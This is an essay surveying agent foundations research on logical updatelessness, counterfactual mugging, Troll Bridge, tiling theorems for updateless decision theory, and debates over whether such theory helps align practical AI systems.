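This has the same structure as the card game with Alice and Bob, and Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. For example, someone who may later have a secret to keep is better off with a policy of declining to answer even when they have nothing to hide. An agent that hadn't yet seen its bit would want to commit to the better policy, so it would rewrite its own decision theory if it could.

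With ordinary uncertainty, UDT would choose its policy from the prior, in which the bit was still a coin toss. A logical inductor has no suitable prior. Its later prices come from trading, not from conditioning its first prices on the theorems proved since. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that those first prices can be almost anything, because little computation has gone into them. An agent that used them to choose its policies would be permanently committed to policies based on arbitrary beliefs. Garrabrant mentions an attempt to construct logical inductors with a proper prior, called universal inductors, but says they do not work for this purpose.

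The standard test case is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10. In the logical version, a distant digit of pi replaces the coin. Logical updatelessness requires an agent that has computed the digit to pay as if it hadn't.

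The logical version also makes Omega's prediction task less clear. Garrabrant's bits are independent of the axioms of arithmetic, so Omega can consider what the agent would do with a different bit without contradicting anything. A false digit of pi, however, conflicts with everything else the agent could compute. Omega can avoid this difficulty by acting before anyone can compute the digit. It estimates how likely the agent is to hand over $1 later if the digit proves odd, and promises to pay $10 with that probability if the digit proves even. This requires no one to imagine false arithmetic, and a policy of paying still has an expected value of $4.50 before the digit is known.

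### Troll Bridge

Proof-based agents have their own form of exploration, called the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. This prevents the agent from knowing its choice in advance, which blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. *Troll Bridge* presents an example by Eisenstat in which the rule itself leads the agent to make a bad choice.

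An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent is certain of everything its logic proves. If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses, and if it gives staying probability zero, it stays. Otherwise it does whatever has the higher expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it had given crossing probability zero, which won't happen as long as its logic is consistent. It looks as though the agent could simply cross. But it can reason as follows:

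1. Suppose my logic proves "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose that I cross.
2. I was then certain that crossing was worse than staying, so I can't have crossed because it looked better. I must have crossed because I had given crossing probability zero.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I do get −10.
4. So if the sentence "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable.

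The agent becomes certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it doesn't cross. It isn't weighing a risk, since it would make the same choice even if the penalty for the explosion were only a millionth of a point.

Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. *Troll Bridge* states without proof that a logical inductor agent with epsilon-exploration may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the Löb argument and stops. A simple learning agent that does no logical reasoning can avoid this outcome if it starts out optimistic enough to cross, because its experience then confirms its optimism.

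One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. In the version that uses only proofs, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and hence that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. The reply compared this to chess, where a player has to work out where a move leads before deciding that only a fool would make it. Otherwise, she may avoid the move only because she always avoids it. This explains well what a counterfactual should do, but it doesn't show that any agent can do it here, and *Troll Bridge* allows that the problem may be too hard.

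### Demski's proposal of 2021

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski starts from a result about bets, which he states without the proof. If an agent's estimate of what would happen if it took an action differs from its estimate conditional on taking it, someone can offer the agent bets on which it is sure to lose. The two estimates should therefore be equal, as EDT holds. But EDT *computes* the counterfactual estimate from the conditional one, so in Troll Bridge a proof of "if I cross, I get −10" is enough to make the agent expect −10 from crossing. To avoid this, Demski proposes keeping the two estimates equal in real situations but letting them differ in some hypothetical ones.

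Suppose an agent's counterfactual estimate for crossing is 10, and it acts on that estimate. If its logic proved that crossing yields −10, its conditional estimate would fall, but its counterfactual estimate would not have to. The agent might still cross because it expected a good outcome, which the troll does not punish. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails, so there is no proof, and the conditional estimate in fact stays at 10, equal to the counterfactual one.

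It is hard to say what would keep them equal in general. Demski considers a permissive theory that requires only that counterfactuals be right about the action actually taken. He applies it to a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and possibly $10 in the big one. The agent starts with the CDT view, on which taking one box is worth 10p dollars and taking both is worth 1 + 10p, where p is the probability that it takes one box. On a rival view, which is correct, they are worth $10 and $1. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. The market's estimate for taking both is now $11. Nothing the agent observes will ever contradict this, and traders who bet on the correct answer of $1 probably lose their money. Garrabrant's trader could sustain a false estimate because bets on the untaken action were void. Here those bets remain open, but the market's own opinion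 decides them, so the false estimate survives.

As possible remedies, Demski suggested adding further axioms for counterfactuals or using a new kind of conditional bet. The bet would be refunded if its condition was false, and its price would not have to follow a proof that the condition implies a given outcome. Such bets would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, and he expected an agent using them to still need the chicken rule. He acknowledged that he had built neither remedy, but described the problem as "mostly settled" apart from the mathematics. That seems too optimistic, because the unsolved mathematical question is whether any system of prices can satisfy his requirement and still learn from experience. He also conceded that none of his proposals deals with counterfactual mugging, and he listed logical updatelessness as a separate open problem.

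### Updatelessness against learning

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, came to doubt that it has a clean solution. Consider an agent that may one day face a counterfactual mugging over the trillionth digit of pi. It currently expects to do better in that situation if its choice does not depend on the digit. In other situations, many of which it can't foresee, it does better if it uses the digit. The same is true of every fact it has yet to learn. It can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. An updateless agent can still learn, but it must decide in advance how its actions will depend on what it learns, using a prior that may be badly wrong.

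Soto is most concerned about what happens when several such agents meet. In the game of chicken, each player wants the other to back down, and a collision is the worst outcome for both. A player who waits to see what the other does can be forced to back down, so each has a reason to commit to aggression before thinking much about the other, and they collide if both do so.

An agent could make the obvious compromise of updating on everything it computes and being updateless only about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, though it would give up the gains from logical muggings. Soto doubts that computing and observing can be sharply separated. He also doubts that rival agents would all agree to give up the possible advantage of committing early.

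In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose partly relaxing updatelessness for agents that have failed to think of some relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revises its prior to include it, then reconsiders its commitments from the revised prior. It remains updateless about everything else. Soto sees this as a choice among partial commitments that leaves the trade-off in place.

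Demski goes further in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines that Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid. UDT keeps paying every week forever because the calculation never changes. Many people who would pay once begin to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the coin is replaced by a digit of pi.

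Demski's main argument is that standard examples of UDT's success assume a prior that fits the problem. A real agent has to learn what problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior that includes many strange possibilities. Suppose its prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward agents for acting on their latest information. UDT may then refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging on Earth to earn the lizards' reward, however much evidence it has that they don't exist. He suggests that an agent should eventually update on each fact it learns, but slowly enough to remain updateless about recent ones. Such an agent would pay Omega for a while and later stop.

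Demski himself raises the obvious objection that an agent that knows it will update later has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't, since it considers its prior the best description of the world it has. He answers with a case in which people must give an AI system a prior but don't know which of two candidates matches their own beliefs. They would want the system to find out which is right and then use it. He also replied that, to his knowledge, nobody had proved that UDT agents would not modify themselves.

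### Would a UDT agent choose to remain one?

Demski and colleagues supplied proofs of this kind in March 2025. A design *tiles* if agents built to it don't want to change it in themselves or their successors. Their simplest theorem concerns the version of UDT that selects a whole policy at once. Its only assumption is that payoffs depend on what a policy does, not on whether the agent modifies itself to do it. Such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The proof is almost immediate, but the setup is unrealistic because the agent would have to compare too many policies.

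They therefore turn to Wei Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time, still from the prior. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, without remembering the first press, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red. One theorem rules out such failures by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as its own. The main theorem replaces this assumption with five others.

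| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further modification |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A modification is worth exactly as much as a harmless action that looks the same, given that the agent would already respond in the way the modification forces |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Told only that its other response will be the one from the best pair of actions, the agent expects at least what the best pair is worth |
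| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to one observation is also the one from the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows this version of UDT, though it need not know which actions result |

Under these conditions the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. An appendix gives a fourth theorem with slightly different faith and coordination assumptions.

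The listed assumptions do not include logical omniscience, but Faith in Joint Argmax requires something close to it. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also takes as given the agent's expected payoff conditional on each action. If those estimates are spurious, the agent may keep taking the five.

They only conjecture a version for logically uncertain agents. This version would have to make up for a bad prior by acting as if it had updated whenever that helps. They illustrate this with a mugging that uses a biased coin, where the agent first sees practice tosses that reveal the bias. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might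 have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody yet knows how to get this behaviour when the evidence comes from computation.

It isn't even clear what counts as an observation in that case, since an agent that thinks for longer changes its beliefs in ways that no list of facts captures. Eisenstat's construction treats the market's next full list of prices as the observation, so that each change in prices becomes a Bayesian update, but it currently allows a market that assigns probability 1 to its prices never changing. Soto and Demski made an earlier attempt to combine UDT with logical induction, but they described the result as "not a very good one", and it did not yield a tiling theorem.

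A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the 2025 assumptions. Its author, a doctoral student in mathematics who signs as Ed, reads the original theorem as relying on logical omniscience. Ed lets the agent misjudge the value of the best pair by up to ε, and shows that self-modification can then look better by at most ε. If the agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results, the apparent advantage of self-modification tends to zero on average. Each modification is still allowed to change only one response.

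Learning alone is not enough for this, and Ed offers three alternative conditions. The first is that the agent's probabilities for its response to one observation don't depend on its response to the other. The second is that the action it takes is at least as good as any alternative, no matter what it does at the other observation, though it may then settle for less than the best overall result. The third is that the agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but ever more rarely. This secures the best result in the long run but doesn't help an agent that decides only once. It also requires each pair of actions to have a stable average payoff, so it doesn't cover Garrabrant's Newcomb-like example, in which the payoff from taking the five depends on how often the agent takes it.

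## Do these problems matter for aligning practical AI systems?

Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers who rely on the usual concepts for thinking about agents, such as a function from actions to rewards, would be in a bad position to understand a powerful AI system, analyse its internals or be confident about its behaviour. These concepts stop working when the agent is part of its environment, and Demski and Garrabrant expect this to matter more as AI systems become smarter. They do not predict that AI systems will cause harm by being "bad at counterfactuals", and they don't expect anyone to write such systems in formal logic. They also don't expect developers to clear up their confusion about agency just by making systems more capable, and note that evolution produced human brains through a brute-force search that involved no such understanding.

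Demski and Garrabrant compare their research to science and most other alignment research to engineering. They start with what confuses them most about agency, whereas an engineer starts with what a system has to do and works back to the problems that need solving. They hope that enough understanding will eventually make alignment more manageable. This approach makes their case hard to test, because it doesn't link any particular research problem to a particular failure. They acknowledge that the full argument for needing such understanding is long and that they haven't tried to give it.

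### Four cases for the research

This work is part of a wider field called agent foundations. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the claims made by the field's defenders into four cases. "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's earlier name for the core of the field.

| Case | What it claims | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research teaches us something useful for AI safety, even if other work would teach us more | It may advance AI capabilities more than it advances alignment |
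| Deconfusion | Nobody can align advanced AI without first becoming less confused about agency | Other research also reduces confusion, and rough insights may not carry over to real systems |
| Precise specification | An exact theory of rationality would let people build an advanced AI system they understand | There may be no such theory, or it may not help with alignment |
| Prediction | An exact theory would predict roughly how any agent will behave, however people built it | The same objections apply, and the theory has to cover far more |

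The last two cases, precise specification and prediction, differ in how many systems the theory must cover. Precise specification needs a theory that lets us understand and predict how at least one advanced AI system will act, so that people could choose to build that system. Prediction needs a theory that does this for every advanced AI system, including neural networks already trained by methods nobody fully understands.

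MIRI's researchers have mostly argued for deconfusion. Demski has also said he expects that people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who makes the prediction case, though the AI safety researcher John Wentworth does. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, has argued that decision theory could reveal ways AI might fail, but he stopped working on it partly because it might speed up AI capabilities.

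Safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the theory is too many steps away from the systems it is meant to help with. Researchers would have to reason from a theory of agency to how machine learning works, and then to how a finished system behaves. Theories in physics are exact enough to support this kind of reasoning, but he expects that MIRI's theories never will be. If he is right, becoming less confused could still help people think about alignment, but they might not learn much about a particular trained model.

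Only the incidental utility case does not compare this research with other kinds. In each of the other cases, the claim is that this research is the most important work in AI safety and that alignment will fail without it. According to Rice and Manheim, this claim holds only if AI safety matters, research on the safety of machine learning is unpromising, and at least one of the three routes from theory to alignment works. A critic can therefore reject the claim of top priority without faulting the theory, by showing that other research is likely to be enough.

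### Dewey's estimate and Soares's reply

Daniel Dewey took roughly this position when he led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he estimated a 20% chance that such research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI. This estimate assumed that little other alignment research had been done, and he lowered it to about 10% when he allowed for other research.

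Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI and CDT were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced system they couldn't describe well enough to trust. He doubted that MIRI's work would lead to such a description. He could find no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone explain or fix a real AI system. Such axioms might take too much computation to use, and approximating them might lose the properties that made them attractive. They might also describe reasoning in terms that don't fit the first advanced systems, especially if those arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017.

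Dewey's second reason was that few AI researchers had taken up the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own advisers, to review five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that it had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, yet Dewey thought it a very significant advance in philosophy. He attributed their lack of interest to social barriers and poor communication, because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work thought well of it. He had no comparable expert support for the work's value to AI.

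The second, lower figure depended on an alternative Dewey found more promising: training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. Such systems could also check with people when unsure. He thought this approach didn't need a perfect model of human judgement, since even a vague one would show that people don't approve of being killed. If a lack of basic theory caused trouble, he expected some informative failures to appear in earlier, less dangerous systems.

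Nate Soares of MIRI replied that basic research need not match particular failures one to one. He said MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with it, and because developers need to understand how their system reasons to keep it directed at the right goals. He compared early design mistakes to the decision in the 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes. He granted that AIXI had had little influence, but said this was because it combined ideas that the field already used. He considered the theories of Bayes, Shannon, Turing and Pearl better precedents.

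These precedents show that basic theory can be very useful to engineers, but not that this particular theory will be. Dewey's worry about timing looks stronger now, because today's advanced AI systems are large trained networks that weren't derived from a theory of rational agency. His confidence in the alternative is harder to assess. One commenter argued that training on human reasoning seemed more promising partly because it had received less criticism. Paul Christiano, whose work had inspired Dewey's alternative, replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise easily, and that MIRI would face many of the same problems. Logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems like those of machine learning. If so, an exact theory of logical uncertainty wouldn't by itself produce a system that people could trust.

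Dewey still favored supporting some of the research, because few others would fund it and he thought a 10% chance of its being useful was enough.

### Is there a theory to find?

In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that this kind of research assumes intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, an assumption he called "realism about rationality." One reader defended the assumption with a story in which some early astronomers insisted that the planets moved in perfect circles, while others said that nature was too messy for any such rule. The first group was wrong about circles, but its successors discovered the laws of planetary motion.

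Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically. If the question were what makes people happy, or which new companies succeed, the first group could spend years refining equations based on unjustified simplifications while the second made progress by experiment. This is a good objection to assuming that intelligence must resemble physics, but not a strong reason to think it doesn't. In a later comment on *Agent foundations* by Alex Altair (2025), Ngo wrote that he now endorsed something very close to the position he had criticised, and that even sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics. He didn't cite any new result as the reason for the change.

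Some critics think the question of counterfactuals in particular will be dissolved rather than answered. There is no exact number of grains at which a pile of sand stops being a heap, and this stops being puzzling once we see how the word "heap" works. Our sense of what would have happened may likewise be a collection of habits that work in ordinary cases, so any exact definition will fail somewhere.

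Demski accepts part of this. In a comment that Rice and Manheim quote, he says he doesn't believe in a true rationality or decision theory "out there in the world", but is still confused after granting that. A program can't leave the matter vague, because it has to output some action. The agent that takes the five dollars follows a definite rule, and observing that counterfactuals are vague doesn't supply a better one. The objection does make a single elegant definition less likely. It also raises the possibility that a trained system could acquire workable habits, as people do, without anyone having defined counterfactuals.

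### The demand for predictions

Altair, who works on agent foundations, wrote that he found it hard to think how experiments would be relevant to his research. He spends his time reading mathematics and trying to formulate and prove theorems. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and would be too dangerous to create for an experiment. He thinks current models don't show the behaviour that interests him, and that researchers already have enough information about agents but need to understand it better. He compares this to computer science, where people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers.

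Critics in the comments wanted the research to have some connection to evidence. Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, saying that both study things experiments can't reach and make no testable predictions about what we can observe. An anonymous commenter noted that people are intelligent agents and that experiments on existing AI models are cheap to run, and questioned why anyone should trust a theory of agency about future AI if it explains nothing about either. The commenter added that we remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another participant replied that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that some of the most valuable scientific concepts, including Turing machines and information theory, came largely from thinking. The anonymous commenter answered that theories of this kind succeeded only because people later tested and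 corrected them.

Altair responded that he does want a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after more than three years he didn't have one. This is a reasonable position for one researcher, but it means outsiders can't tell slow progress from a dead end. His comparison with Turing is also weaker than it looks. He had written that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. One commenter thought that Turing's practical work on computers had followed from his theory, and another recalled that Turing had designed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Altair admitted that he wasn't confident of his version. Turing's theory still proved enormously useful, although nobody had chosen it for its practical use.

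Cole Wyeth, another participant, said this way of thinking had led him to expect that language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting sequences drawn from the universal distribution, the weighted mixture of all programs that AIXI uses to make predictions. They apparently are, though he called the evidence very loose. This suggests that an idealised theory of prediction can be informative about real models, but it has no bearing on how an agent should evaluate actions it won't take.

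### Why MIRI parted with its team

In 2024 MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. As AI capabilities advanced, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI praised the team's work and called its subject one of the most crucial challenges facing humanity.

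The stated reason therefore concerns time, not relevance. But MIRI was by then campaigning for a halt to frontier AI development, which would provide time. One commenter asked why it wouldn't keep supporting research that would be valuable during a halt. A MIRI staff member replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and was open to such projects, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He still considered the team's existence a net benefit. MIRI's leaders had evidently lost some confidence both in the schedule and in this approach relative to others. That doesn't show that the problems don't matter, and the work has continued, including tiling results in 2025.

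### What theorem-proving models change

AI systems built on language models now prove major theorems, including some that had been open for decades. Nobody gave these systems an explicit theory of logical uncertainty, but they must still decide which lines of argument to pursue before they know which will succeed. They therefore handle logical uncertainty somehow, using methods they acquired in training.

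This counts against the idea that developers need a theory of logical uncertainty before they can build a system that is good at mathematics. It also counts against what Soares had told Dewey, that a design for very general AI with a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work. Missing theory might then have stopped developers before their systems became powerful, but in mathematics, at least, it hasn't stopped them.

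Success at mathematics doesn't affect Soares's claim that developers need to understand how a system reasons. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding how the model found the proof or trusting its confidence, but no such checker exists for most questions about what an AI system will do. We also learn little about logical counterfactuals from success at mathematics, because a system can prove a theorem without reasoning about what would follow if its own program gave a different output.

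### Embedded agents in machine learning theory

Some of the ideas have reached researchers outside MIRI's circle. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) adopt Demski and Garrabrant's idea that an agent should model itself as part of its environment. Most of the team works at Google, and it includes Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI.

Their agent's hypotheses are whole "universes", each of which generates the agent's own actions as well as its observations. When the agent acts, it gives more weight to the universes that made the action likely, so its own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. The agent chooses by EDT, so it cooperates with an identical copy of itself in the twin prisoner's dilemma. It can also cooperate when it is less certain that its opponent will make the same choice. Suppose the opponent makes the same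 choice as the agent with probability p and otherwise picks at random. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 1 + p and defecting 2 − p, so the agent cooperates if p is above one half.

Meulemans and colleagues also show that beliefs of this kind follow from preferring simple explanations. If K is the length of the shortest program that produces something, the similarity S between an agent and the rest of its world is roughly

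S ≈ K(agent) + K(rest of the world) − K(both together) + a constant

Suppose two agents each take 1,000 bits to describe, but 1,010 bits are enough to describe both because they share most of their code. S is then about 990 plus the constant, and a prior that favours short programs gives the pair far more weight than it would if they were unrelated. The proof shows that any such prior links some agents to their environments, whichever programming language one uses to measure length.

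The treatment of counterfactuals is less satisfying. Conditioning on an action fails if the action has probability zero, so Meulemans and colleagues assume that every possible history has positive probability. They note that including one completely random universe among the hypotheses ensures this. But if only that universe allows a certain action, taking the action would convince the agent that its world is random, and the agent would estimate the action's value based on that belief. The cosmic ray example has the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues leave functional decision theory aside, partly because it is hard to formalise in their setting and partly because it has little connection with current prediction models.

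They also prove that an agent which always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to settle on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even when the true universe is among its hypotheses. The proof builds on earlier work about "dogmatic beliefs", which keep an agent from trying the actions that would correct them, much as spurious counterfactuals do.

The theory also depends on oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. No ordinary program can compute these answers, so the theory doesn't explain how an agent with limited computing power should reason. It does offer a formal account of how an agent can learn about others from its own choices. This matters for practical AI because many copies of one model may have to interact with each other, and current models already predict actions and observations together.

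### Trust between human and AI reasoners

In a 2026 project, Demski and Anson Berns model human progress and AI progress as two logical inductors and study when one should trust the other. Garrabrant and colleagues had shown that a logical inductor learns to trust its own future beliefs, but people who rely on an AI system's conclusions have to trust a different reasoner, often on questions they can't yet settle themselves.

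Demski says the approach takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores updatelessness, so it leaves out the hardest of the decision theory problems that he and Garrabrant set out in 2018. That may be acceptable for the question of when to rely on another reasoner's judgement, at least where the answer doesn't depend on the two reasoners predicting each other's choices. If the project succeeds, the theory of logical uncertainty could help align AI before anyone has a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals.
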